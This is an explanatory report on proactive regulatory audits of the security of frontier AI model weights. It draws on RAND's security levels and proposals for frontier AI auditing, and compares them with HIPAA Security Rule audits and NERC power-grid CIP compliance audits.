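# Regulatory audits of the security of AI model weights before an incident

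## What model weights are and what a security audit does

In a security audit, an examiner compares how an organisation protects something valuable with a stated standard, and reports where the protection falls short. Regulators of hospitals, power grids, defence contractors, banks and nuclear plants use these audits, often before anything has gone wrong. Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for the model weights held by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make a model work, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

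### Weights and where copies of them sit

A language model turns text into numbers, passes these through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the values it multiplies by and adds, and a large model has billions of them. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the model predicts text well.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that is the starting point for most later work on the subject. The report's cost figures explain why someone would steal them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the architecture,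 which sets out the order of the model's operations, but RAND notes that an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

A developer that keeps its weights closed runs the model on servers it controls, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. A cybersecurity professor quoted by CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* called such safeguards "effectively meaningless" for open weights. They are just as ineffective if someone steals closed weights and runs the model elsewhere.

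A developer usually has more than one copy of a model's weights. The cluster of machines that trains the model saves snapshots during training. Inference servers, which answer users' requests, load the weights into memory. Backups hold more copies, and researchers make others to modify and test. RAND sorted the places that need protection into five environments: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an online interface, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Cloud companies may own the buildings and servers in any of these. Weights are sometimes also stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, though the speaker expected that practice to fade.

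Some internal copies of a model are more dangerous than the version sold to customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists "helpful-only" versions without built-in safeguards, which staff use for safety testing, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A company might protect its main model well but leave one of these on a less secure research server. RAND notes that if a less secure copy exists, an attacker can still steal the weights, however good the rest of the system is. An auditor therefore needs an inventory of copies before examining how they are protected, because a gap in the inventory weakens every later finding.

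When someone steals model weights, the owner keeps the original, but no one can recall the stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for models that companies release on purpose, where hosting sites can take a file down but people who have already saved it can keep it and pass it on. A bank can reissue stolen cards, but a developer has no equivalent step short of making the stolen model obsolete.

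An audit of weights covers only part of what a developer can lose. In distillation, an outsider asks a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers, which copies abilities without taking the weights file. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND counts distillation among the attacks on weights, but developers defend against it mostly by monitoring customers' queries. Research ideas are even harder to protect. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them.

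### RAND's five security levels

The protection that model weights need depends on who is trying to attack them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, catalogued 38 ways of attacking weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. From this it derived five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

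| Level | Attacker the system can likely stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Access log, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Logs of all sensitive interactions, monitoring of weight copies, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by more than one person, automated anomaly detection |
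| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware protection for logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against states as well as criminals and insiders, and most of the current argument is about that step. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet attainable and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

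RAND offered its lists of measures as information for security teams, and wrote that they were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company could implement every measure listed for a level and still not stop the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop, so competent examiners could disagree about whether a given company is "at SL3".

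Security standards for AI are still being developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for the top security level, written with AI data centres in mind. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field needed most. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance, and technical standards with measurable baselines were also among the priorities. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments and audits to AI laboratories, as the paper discloses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on weight security in 11 of the 12 company policies published at the time.

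The most recent estimate of the leading developers' security comes from the Financial Times, which reported in early December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic responded that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify the report. Some months earlier, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put frontier companies at roughly SL3 and credited Anthropic with at least one measure from the SL4 list. The two estimates agree, but neither came with the underlying evidence, so an outsider cannot tell which systems the assessors examined or how much access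 they had.

### The public record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both findings can be true if leaks by people with legitimate access are counted separately from thefts by intruders.

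Public reporting up to early December 2026 does not appear to contain a confirmed theft either. Apart from the April 2026 incident in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the nearest case is Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies and is not a frontier developer. Intruders got in twice in October, the second time through an outside cloud provider. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that they obtained datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, adds that attackers in some cases reached partially created AI models. It is unclear whether they took usable weights.

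The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. A regulator who waits for an incident before acting may therefore not learn that one has happened. The lack of known cases also makes auditing harder, because nobody can show from experience which controls prevent the theft of weights. For now, auditors have to learn this from breaches of other kinds of systems.

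### What a proactive audit is

A proactive audit examines controls against a stated standard without being prompted by an incident or complaint. A control is a rule, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. Examples include a locked server room and a policy on who may enter it.

An investigation, by contrast, starts from an event and works back to its causes. In certification, an assessor confirms that an organisation meets a fixed standard, and customers or authorities rely on the certificate. An audit can inform the decision to certify, but it can also end in a list of corrective actions, which are repairs with deadlines and a later check that the organisation made them. Model evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, rather than who could steal its weights.

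People most easily confuse security audits with penetration tests, in which authorised specialists try to break in. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the testers had limited time and methods and because a test in March gives little assurance about who has access in September. An auditor can use a penetration test as one piece of evidence among several.

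Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most developed proposal for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside experts with extensive access to confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims and compare company practice with relevant standards. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues regard the top two levels as not yet feasible. Unlike RAND's levels, which grade a company's protection, these levels grade the audit, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's security is poor.

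### Audit evidence

Suppose a developer has a rule that two managers must approve any request to read the full weights. The auditor reads documents to confirm that the rule exists and learn what it covers. Interviews show whether staff understand the rule and what they do when a server fails at night and one manager is asleep. The auditor matches a sample of approval records against log entries to check whether people followed the rule on particular days. In a technical test, the auditor has an engineer try to read the weights with only one approval to see whether the attempt succeeds.

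Documents and interviews mainly help an auditor judge a control's design, meaning whether the rule would work if everyone followed it. Judging operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked throughout a period, is harder. It requires records from the whole period, and the auditor, not the company, should choose the sample. A technical test adds certainty about whether the control worked on the day of the test. A desk audit, in which the auditor reviews only submitted documents, therefore costs less and proves less than an audit with visits and tests. Self-attestation, an organisation's own statement that it meets a standard, proves even less.

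Sampling can also miss violations. If staff skipped the second approval in a fraction *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* cases will contain no violation with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 per cent, a sample of 25 misses the problem about 28 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5 per cent. A sample of 60 is adequate for finding sloppy habits but not theft, which may take only a single read. If one read in 10,000 is illegitimate, a sample of 60 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. An auditor of weights therefore has good reason to run automated checks across the entire log, and to find out whether someone could read the weights without leaving an entry.

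Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the AI system changes. They propose continuous automated monitoring between periodic in-depth audits.

### Three controls and two kinds of auditor

Access logging, contingency planning and secure deletion are a useful test of what an audit can establish because they cover a copy of the weights from first use to disposal.

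An access log records who or what read, copied, changed or moved an asset, and when. Logging access by software matters for weights because software reads them far more often than people do. RAND's lists start with a basic log at SL1 and add human and automated monitoring by SL3. At SL4 the logs have hardware protection, which makes it harder for intruders to erase their traces.

A contingency plan is a prepared and tested plan for keeping or restoring operations and containing damage after a failure or attack. For model weights, these two purposes conflict because each backup protects against loss but is also another copy that could be stolen. RAND's study excluded planning for the aftermath of a theft, so an auditor would have to find a standard for that elsewhere.

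Secure deletion means removing data so that nobody can recover it, by overwriting it, destroying the storage device or destroying the encryption key. Destroying the key is quick, but it fails if an unencrypted copy of the data or another copy of the key survives. RAND's overview of measures includes monitoring of weight copies but has no separate entry for deleting old ones.

The law can assign audits to the regulator's own staff or require the company to hire a private auditor. Public inspectors do not depend on the company for their fees, and a statute can give them power to demand records, but they may lack specialist expertise. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly for that reason, though they acknowledge the danger when the company being audited pays the auditor. Their remedies include disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors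 and AI companies, and a body to supervise the auditors. Within the industry, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has backed letting independent evaluators into companies' internal systems, ProtoThema reported.

Under either arrangement the auditor becomes a security risk, because its files would describe where copies of the weights are and which defences are weak. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes some made through vendors who hold sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

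## US health data: audits under the HIPAA Security Rule

Since 2009, US law has required the government to audit how hospitals, insurers and their contractors protect patient data. The regulator has completed two rounds of audits, one starting in 2011 and the other covering 2016 and 2017, and announced a third in December 2024. The audits are relevant to model weights because the rule behind them covers access logs, contingency plans and disposal of data. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, assesses how the audits went.

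The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write national standards for health information. One result was the Security Rule, which covers electronic health information that identifies a patient and has applied to most of the organisations it regulates since April 2005. The rule binds health plans, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their data, together called "covered entities". It also binds "business associates", the outside companies that handle patient data for them. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule.

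The Security Rule applies to both one-doctor practices and national hospital chains, so it leaves organisations a lot of choice. They may use any measures that meet its standards reasonably and appropriately, given their size, technical systems, costs and risks. The detailed specifications under each standard are either "required" or "addressable". An organisation must carry out the required ones, but it may replace an addressable one with an equivalent measure if it documents why the original would not be reasonable and appropriate in its case. Auditors therefore have to judge whether an organisation's choices were reasonable, as well as check whether controls exist.

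### What the protocol tells auditors to ask for

HHS publishes the protocol that its auditors use, last updated in July 2018. The protocol divides the HIPAA rules into 180 elements. Each one pairs a passage of the rules with questions for the organisation and a list of documents to collect. These are the main elements on logging, contingency planning and disposal:

| Element | What the organisation must do | Grade | What the auditor asks for |
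|---|---|---|---|
| Audit controls | Record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data | Required | How the organisation chose which systems to monitor; evidence that it records and examines activity |
| Activity review | Regularly review logs, access reports and incident reports | Required | Frequency of reviews; records of past reviews and who certified them; whether key systems can keep logs and have logging switched on |
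| Data backup | Keep retrievable, exact copies | Required | Frequency, location, encryption and key management; results of restoration tests |
| Disaster recovery | Be able to restore lost data | Required | Step-by-step procedure and time frame; results of restoration tests |
| Emergency operation | Keep the processes that protect the data running in an emergency | Required | The procedure, and evidence that those processes continue |
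| Testing and revision | Test and revise contingency plans periodically | Addressable | Methods and frequency of tests; results; repairs made afterwards |
| Disposal | Deal with the final disposition of data and the media that hold it | Required | How staff sanitise and dispose of media, and how they verify the result |
| Media re-use | Remove data before anyone re-uses the media | Required | Evidence of removal, and of a check before re-use |
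| Accountability | Record movements of hardware and media, and who is responsible | Addressable | Tracking records, including for personally owned devices |

The auditor has to check whether logs exist and whether anyone reads them. The rule sets no minimum list of events to record and requires reviews only "regularly". It also requires every user to have a unique name or number, without which a log can show that an account opened a record but not which person was using it. Auditors also ask for lists of shared accounts and of service accounts, which software uses.

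The contingency requirements are weakest on testing. An organisation must have plans for backup, recovery and emergency operation, but periodic testing of those plans is addressable, so it can document a reason for doing something else. The protocol partly compensates by having auditors request restoration test results under the required backup and recovery elements. Most of the questions concern the loss of data or of access to it. Theft of backups comes up mainly in the questions about encryption, keys and storage.

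The rule also requires a procedure for reaching patient data in an emergency. Auditors ask who can start the procedure, whether the system limits it to those people, and how access returns to normal afterwards. These questions matter because an intruder could also use the procedure to bypass the usual access rules.

For disposal and re-use, the auditor looks for proof that someone checked the result. Data removed from media before re-use should be "unusable, inaccessible, and indecipherable". Keeping a record of where hardware and media have gone is addressable rather than required. With disposal records alone, an auditor can confirm that staff wiped the drives on the list but cannot detect a drive missing from it.

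Nearly all the evidence consists of documents. Auditors ask management some questions, but the protocol repeatedly instructs them to "obtain and review" documentation. Even for automatic log-off, which an auditor could test by leaving a computer idle for a few minutes, the protocol suggests screenshots or system settings as evidence. None of the elements in the table instructs the auditor to try to get past a control.

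The instructions for submitting documents make it somewhat harder to create evidence just for the audit. Organisations upload specific files to a web portal, normally in the version in use on the date of the audit notice, which should exclude policies written afterwards. If an organisation has too few examples of a control in use, it supplies older ones to complete the sample. If it has none, it must say so in writing.

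### The audits of 2011 to 2017

Congress created the duty to audit in the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009 (the HITECH Act), which promoted electronic health records. Under the relevant section, which is one sentence long, HHS "shall provide for periodic audits" to ensure that covered entities and business associates comply. Congress did not specify how often the audits should happen, how many organisations they should cover, what method auditors should use or what should follow a bad result.

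The Office for Civil Rights began its audits with a pilot in 2011 and 2012, which examined the controls and processes of 115 covered entities. *HHS Posts Audit Protocol Online*, a note by the law firm Hunton on the first published protocol, reported that the office's director expected the programme to become "permanent and robust". That protocol had 77 procedures for the Security Rule and 88 for the rules on privacy and breach notification.

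In 2013 the department's own Inspector General found that the office had not assessed the risks, set priorities or put controls in place for the periodic audits that the HITECH Act required. According to Healthcare Dive, another Inspector General report described the office's oversight as primarily reactive and found that the office had not fully documented the corrective action in 26 per cent of its closed privacy cases.

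For the second round, the office planned 200 remote desk audits on a small subset of the requirements and 10 to 25 full-scale audits with site visits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New OCR HIPAA Audit Protocol Can Assist Providers*. Organisations would have ten business days to respond, according to Foley & Lardner's *OCR Releases Updated HIPAA Audit Protocol and Business Associate Listing Template*. In 2016 and 2017 the office, with help from contractors, carried out 207 desk audits, covering 166 covered entities and 41 business associates. As of June 2024 it had not completed any of the on-site audits.

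According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the desk audits showed that in many cases organisations had made negligible efforts to comply or could not provide evidence of a serious attempt. Even a narrow review of documents can therefore identify organisations that have barely started to comply.

### The Inspector General's 2024 review

From April 2021 to June 2024, the Inspector General's staff reviewed how the office had run the programme between 2016 and 2020. They read 30 of the 207 final audit reports, all of them on hospitals and health systems, along with the drafts and the organisations' responses. They also examined the office's procedures, contracts with the companies that helped with the audits, and reports to Congress, and interviewed its managers.

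They found that the whole round had covered only 8 of the 180 elements in the protocol, and that no single audit had covered all eight. Three of the eight concerned privacy notices and patients' right to see their records, and three concerned notification after a breach. Only two came from the Security Rule: risk analysis, in which an organisation assesses the threats to its data, and risk management, in which it acts on that assessment.

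The office chose those two because its 2012 audits and later investigations had shown that organisations struggled with both. A poor risk analysis may also point to problems elsewhere. But the desk audits covered none of the physical or technical safeguards, and none of the elements in the table above. A hospital could have done well without a working access log, a tested backup or any procedure for wiping old drives. The Inspector General concluded that checking two administrative requirements is generally not enough to show whether an organisation's protections work.

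The second main finding was that the office did not require audited organisations to take corrective action and did not confirm whether they had. It identified more than 70 organisations with serious compliance problems but opened only three compliance reviews, which are formal investigations that do not depend on a complaint. One was about the Security Rule, and the other two were about privacy and breach notification. The office had no written criteria for when a bad audit should lead to a compliance review.

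The office opens a compliance review for every reported breach that affects 500 or more people. After the desk audits, it opened three reviews, or about 4 for every 100 organisations with serious problems. An organisation was therefore far more likely to face a formal investigation after a breach of that size than after an audit that found serious problems.

The findings on scope and follow-up are better supported than the conclusion that the programme failed to improve security. They apply to all 207 audits and come largely from the office's own procedures and records, so it matters little that the 30 reports covered only hospitals and health systems. The Inspector General's staff inferred the failure from the narrow scope and the missing follow-up, and did not compare the later security of audited organisations with that of others. Their wording also varies, from "was not effective" in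 a heading to "likely was not effective" in the summary of findings.

The Inspector General still found that the office had met its legal duty, because the HITECH Act required periodic audits and the office had carried some out. The office did no more audits between 2017 and the end of the period under review, and it had not documented how often it intended to do them. A legislature that wants regular audits of particular controls, followed by repairs, would have to write both requirements into the law.

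### The dispute over compelling repairs

The Inspector General recommended that the office extend its audits to physical and technical safeguards, adopt standards for getting deficiencies corrected on time, define when an audit should lead to a compliance review, and measure whether audits improve security. The office agreed to three of the four recommendations, although it made the wider scope conditional on funding. It rejected the one on correcting deficiencies.

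The office's main argument was that, under the HITECH Act, an organisation can pay a civil money penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective action plan, and paying does not oblige the organisation to fix the problem. The office also cannot make anyone sign a settlement that contains such a plan. It would need a court order to force a repair, and it had asked Congress for the authority to seek one. For example, the office wrote that if an organisation left patients' information publicly available on the internet, it could not compel the organisation to take the information down.

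The office also objected that it lacked the staff to negotiate a plan with every organisation that had deficiencies, and that trying to would take investigators away from complaints and breaches. It had designed the audits to be voluntary and to give technical assistance. Fewer organisations might agree to an audit if it could lead to a penalty.

The HHS Office of Inspector General disagreed with the Office for Civil Rights about the effect of a penalty, saying that an organisation that pays one is still subject to the HIPAA rules and remains in violation until it corrects the deficiency. The Inspector General conceded that the HITECH Act does not expressly require organisations to resolve audit findings, and supported the office's request for court powers. It said that until Congress granted those powers, the office should at least warn audited organisations that uncorrected deficiencies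 could lead to a compliance review and a penalty. It also pointed out that the office itself had chosen to make participation voluntary.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The Inspector General described the organisation's duty, which continues after it has paid, while the office described its own powers, which do not include ordering the repair. Both can be right, in which case an organisation willing to pay could leave a known weakness in place for some time.

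The legal argument only partly answers the recommendation, because the office could set a deadline, ask for evidence of the repair and open a compliance review if it received none, without a court order. It already obtains many repairs without one. In 2024 it required corrective action in 663 of the 1,370 complaint investigations it completed, according to HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. The objection about staff is stronger, because staff would have to read the evidence and chase the organisations that send nothing.

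The HHS Office of Inspector General closed the disputed recommendation as unimplemented on 15 July 2026, with no new procedure adopted. It lists the other three recommendations as implemented.

Congress has also tried to encourage better security by rewarding it. Since an amendment in January 2021, HHS has had to consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. If it did, it may get a smaller fine or an early and favourable end to an audit. This gives organisations a reason to keep records of their controls over time, but does little about an organisation that has already decided not to fix a deficiency.

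### Repairs after a breach

The office gets its most detailed commitments to fix problems from settlements, which usually follow a breach or a complaint. The organisation typically pays less than the penalty it could have faced and accepts a corrective action plan, which the office monitors, often for one to three years. In 2024 the office resolved 22 investigations through settlements or penalties, totalling about $9.9 million.

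These cases can take years. A genetic testing company reported a breach in March 2020, after a phishing attack that January exposed the data of 225,370 people, and the legal press reported its settlement in November 2026. According to The Legal 500's *OCR Settles HIPAA Security Rule Violations For $700K* (2026), the office found that the company had not done a thorough risk analysis, had no procedures to end people's access when they left, and had not given users unique identifiers. The company agreed to pay $700,000 and follow a repair plan under two years of monitoring.

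An audit before the attack might have found all three failures, since the published protocol has an element for each. A desk audit like those of 2016 and 2017 would have covered only one of them, the risk analysis. Even after an audit, the company might not have fixed anything, since the office rarely followed up.

Other recent cases have followed a similar course. Star Group's health plan settled in April 2026 over an October 2021 ransomware attack, according to National Law Review's *HHS Restructuring and New Enforcement Signal Increased Focus on Privacy* (2026). The plan agreed to pay $245,000 and carry out the risk analysis that the office had found missing. TechTarget reported that the office had by then completed 13 investigations under an initiative focused on risk analysis.

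### The audit round announced in December 2024

The office attributes the long gap between audit rounds to a lack of money, and its workload supports this. In its reply to the Inspector General, it reported that complaints of all kinds, including those about civil rights, rose from 11,426 in the 2010 fiscal year to 46,401 in 2023. Over the same period, reports of large health data breaches rose from 2 to 721, while the number of investigators fell from 130 to 91. Complaints and breach reports keep arriving even when the office is short of staff, so audits are the easiest work to postpone.

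Official statements conflict on whether the third round of audits began in 2024. In its report to Congress for that year, the HHS Office for Civil Rights stated that it had begun no audits because it lacked the money. But HHS announced on its programme page, last reviewed on 31 December 2024, that the 2024–2025 audits had begun. The HIPAA Journal reported that Tim Noonan, the office's deputy director for health information privacy, also confirmed that they had started that December.

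The difference most likely comes from how the office counted audits. It could have launched the round in December 2024 and opened the first audits of individual organisations in 2025, which would make the total for 2024 zero. The office does not appear to have explained the difference. In its report to Congress for 2022, it gave the same financial reason for starting no audits, so the sentence may also be standard wording that nobody revised for the final weeks of 2024.

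The new round is smaller than the last one but concentrates on security. The office planned to review 50 covered entities and business associates against the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. It has not published a list of those provisions. A health care lawyer interviewed in *HIPAA Resuming Audits; Know What to Expect* (Freeman, 2025) expected them to include risk analysis, reviews of system activity, and data backup and disaster recovery plans. If so, auditors would check log reviews and contingency planning, which the 2016 and 2017 audits left out. The lawyer did not mention disposal of media.

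No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The office had promised an industry report once the audits were finished, and at the conference covered in Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), it said it still expected to publish one. So it is unclear how many of the 50 audits are complete, what the office found and whether any organisation has had to fix anything.

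The office also prepared a 41-question survey for the organisations audited in the previous round, in 2016 and 2017, to find out what those audits had achieved. The questions included how the organisations had responded to the findings and whether the audit had helped them comply. The office promised not to use the answers in enforcement, which should make them more candid. But the answers are self-reported, and the survey came about seven years after the audits, when many of the staff involved had probably moved on.

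The office's capacity remains uncertain. It took 12 enforcement actions in 2025, a year that began with layoffs and reorganisation, down from 23 in 2024, according to figures from the law firm BakerHostetler in TechTarget's *Data privacy enforcement actions shift focus to business associates*. In May 2026 HHS announced a separate division within the office for health information privacy, data and cybersecurity, with its own experts and senior leadership. The new division may protect the audit programme from competing work, but creating it does not by itself fund more auditors.

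### The proposed Security Rule

HHS proposed a stricter rule in January 2025, and it is still pending. Summaries such as CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026) list yearly compliance audits, inventories of technology assets and network maps among the proposed requirements. Organisations would also have to restore systems within 72 hours of a cyber incident and end departing employees' access within 24 hours.

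Several of these changes would make an auditor's work easier. An auditor can check a recovery test more objectively against a 72-hour limit than against what is "reasonable and appropriate". An inventory of assets would help reveal a missing drive that disposal records cannot show. Organisations would be responsible for the yearly audits themselves, and federal auditors would not visit them every year. The yearly audits would provide evidence more often than the government's occasional rounds, but the audited organisation would have more control over that evidence.

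In December 2025, more than 100 hospital systems and an association of health care information executives asked HHS to withdraw the proposal, objecting to "crushing regulatory burdens". TechTarget's *OCR begins reviewing proposed HIPAA Security Rule comments* reports that the Office for Civil Rights received about 4,745 comments and was still reviewing them in April 2026. Morgan Lewis reported that the office would also weigh the proposal against the national cyber strategy that President Trump issued in March 2026, which calls for "common sense regulation". The final version could therefore be much less demanding than the draft.

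In mid-2026 the projected date for a final rule was July 2027. Several web pages wrongly describe the proposal as final. HHS did finalise a HIPAA rule on 16 November 2026, but it amends the Privacy Rule and mainly covers patients' access to their records and care coordination, as National Law Review's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* explains.

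## The North American power grid: scheduled compliance audits

Companies that run the North American power grid must follow cybersecurity rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Auditors check compliance on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A failed audit normally leads to a repair that the auditor checks, and sometimes to a fine, whereas the health data audits of 2016 and 2017 rarely led to follow-up.

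### Who writes, audits and enforces the standards

Congress created the system in 2005, two years after a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit company, develops the standards. Teams drawn largely from the industry write them, and industry members vote on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, then approves the standards or sends them back, and it can order NERC to deal with a particular problem. NERC delegates most auditing and enforcement to six regional organisations, though FERC can also audit and penalise operators itself. Canadian provinces apply the standards under their own laws.

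Charges on electricity users pay for NERC and the regional organisations, so auditors do not depend on fees from the companies they examine. The industry's main influence is over the content of the standards.

About 1,673 US organisations had to comply with the CIP standards in June 2025, according to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). How much each must do depends on the damage an attacker could cause through its computer systems, which operators rate as high, medium or low impact. For example, a control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnected grid is at least medium impact. Low-impact systems have far fewer requirements, although FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for them in March.

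The timing of audits depends on an operator's role and risk. Under NERC's Rules of Procedure, auditors visit the organisations with the most control over the grid at least every three years. These are reliability coordinators, which oversee a wide area; balancing authorities, which match generation to demand; and transmission operators, which run high-voltage lines. For others, such as a company that only owns power plants, the regional auditor sets the interval after assessing the operator's risk. The auditor also uses this assessment to help choose which standards to examine, so a single audit does not cover every requirement. Between audits, the regional organisation can make spot checks or ask operators to certify their own compliance.

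### An audit from notice to closure

About 90 days before a transmission operator's three-year audit, the regional auditor usually sends notice with a list of the standards it will examine. NERC also publishes the worksheets that auditors use. *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional organisations, announced new worksheets for standards that take effect in 2028. The operator can therefore use the notice period to correct its current settings and organise its files, but it cannot honestly create records of work it did not do in the previous three years.

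The auditor generally asks for evidence in two rounds. The operator first lists everything in scope, including its systems and the people with access to them. The auditor then selects items from those lists and asks for the supporting records, such as the approval for one engineer's access or the update history of one server. This prevents the operator from choosing its best examples, but the auditor cannot sample a server that the operator left off the list.

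During the site visit, auditors compare the documents with what people do. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes how FERC staff inspect equipment in the field, interview the employees responsible for each task and watch them carry out procedures. Regional auditors use much the same methods. Neither group normally tries to break in, unlike the testers in the attack exercises that some bank regulators require.

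If the evidence does not show compliance, the auditor refers the problem to enforcement staff. The operator then has to fix the violation and prevent it from happening again. It sets out the repairs in a formal mitigation plan, with milestones no more than three months apart. When it has finished, it certifies the work, and the regional organisation checks the evidence.

The regional organisation can close a minor case without a penalty once the operator has fixed the problem. In a serious case it proposes a penalty, which the operator may accept, negotiate or contest. NERC reviews the result and files it with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it.

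Operators report most violations themselves, so many cases start without an audit finding. An operator that reports a problem before an auditor discovers it can receive a smaller penalty. Operators with good internal checks may also log minor problems and submit them in batches. The prospect of an audit strengthens these incentives, since an operator that conceals a violation may have to explain it later. But operators can report only what they notice, so a short list of self-reports may reflect either good security or poor monitoring.

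In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million settlement, one of the largest penalties, covering 127 violations. It withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy. NERC rated 13 violations as serious risk, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal, but concluded that together they posed a serious risk to the grid. Many had lasted a long time or happened repeatedly. NERC blamed weak management involvement, deficient documents and training, and poor communication between business units about who was responsible for what. The company also agreed to strengthen senior oversight and centralise its compliance work.

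Since 2020 NERC has filed CIP violations confidentially because the details could help an attacker. The policy protects operators with unrepaired weaknesses, but it also prevents the public from seeing how often audits lead to penalties.

### Logs, recovery plans and old equipment

In December 2026 the versions in force are CIP-007-6 for logging, CIP-009-6 for recovery plans and CIP-011-3 for re-use and disposal. NERC's *Implementation Plan* lists all three for retirement when revised versions take effect. According to ReliabilityFirst, the revised versions take effect on 1 July 2028 and may be adopted early. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) gives the same date for Ontario.

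| Control | What the operator must do | Interval or retention period | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logging | Record detected logins, failed access attempts and malicious code | Continuous | High and medium impact |
| Log retention | Keep those logs | At least 90 days | High impact; medium impact at control centres |
| Log review | Examine a summary or sample for incidents that nobody has detected | At least every 15 days | High impact |
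| Recovery plan test | Recover from a real incident, or hold a paper, tabletop or operational exercise | At least every 15 months | High impact; medium impact at control centres |
| Backup test | Test a sample of the information needed for recovery | At least every 15 months | High impact; medium impact at control centres |
| Full recovery exercise | Carry out the plan in an environment that resembles the live one | At least every 36 months | High impact |
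| Re-use | Prevent anyone from retrieving sensitive system information | Before releasing the equipment | High and medium impact |
| Disposal | Prevent retrieval, or destroy the storage media | Before disposal | High and medium impact |

Fixed intervals make some failures easy to establish. A gap of 16 days between log reviews of a high-impact system violates NERC's *CIP-007-6*, whereas under the health data rule an auditor has to judge whether an organisation reviews its logs "regularly". The NERC standard also requires an alert when logging fails on high-impact systems, and on medium-impact ones that outside networks can reach. An intruder who switches off the log should therefore trigger a warning, if the system can produce one.

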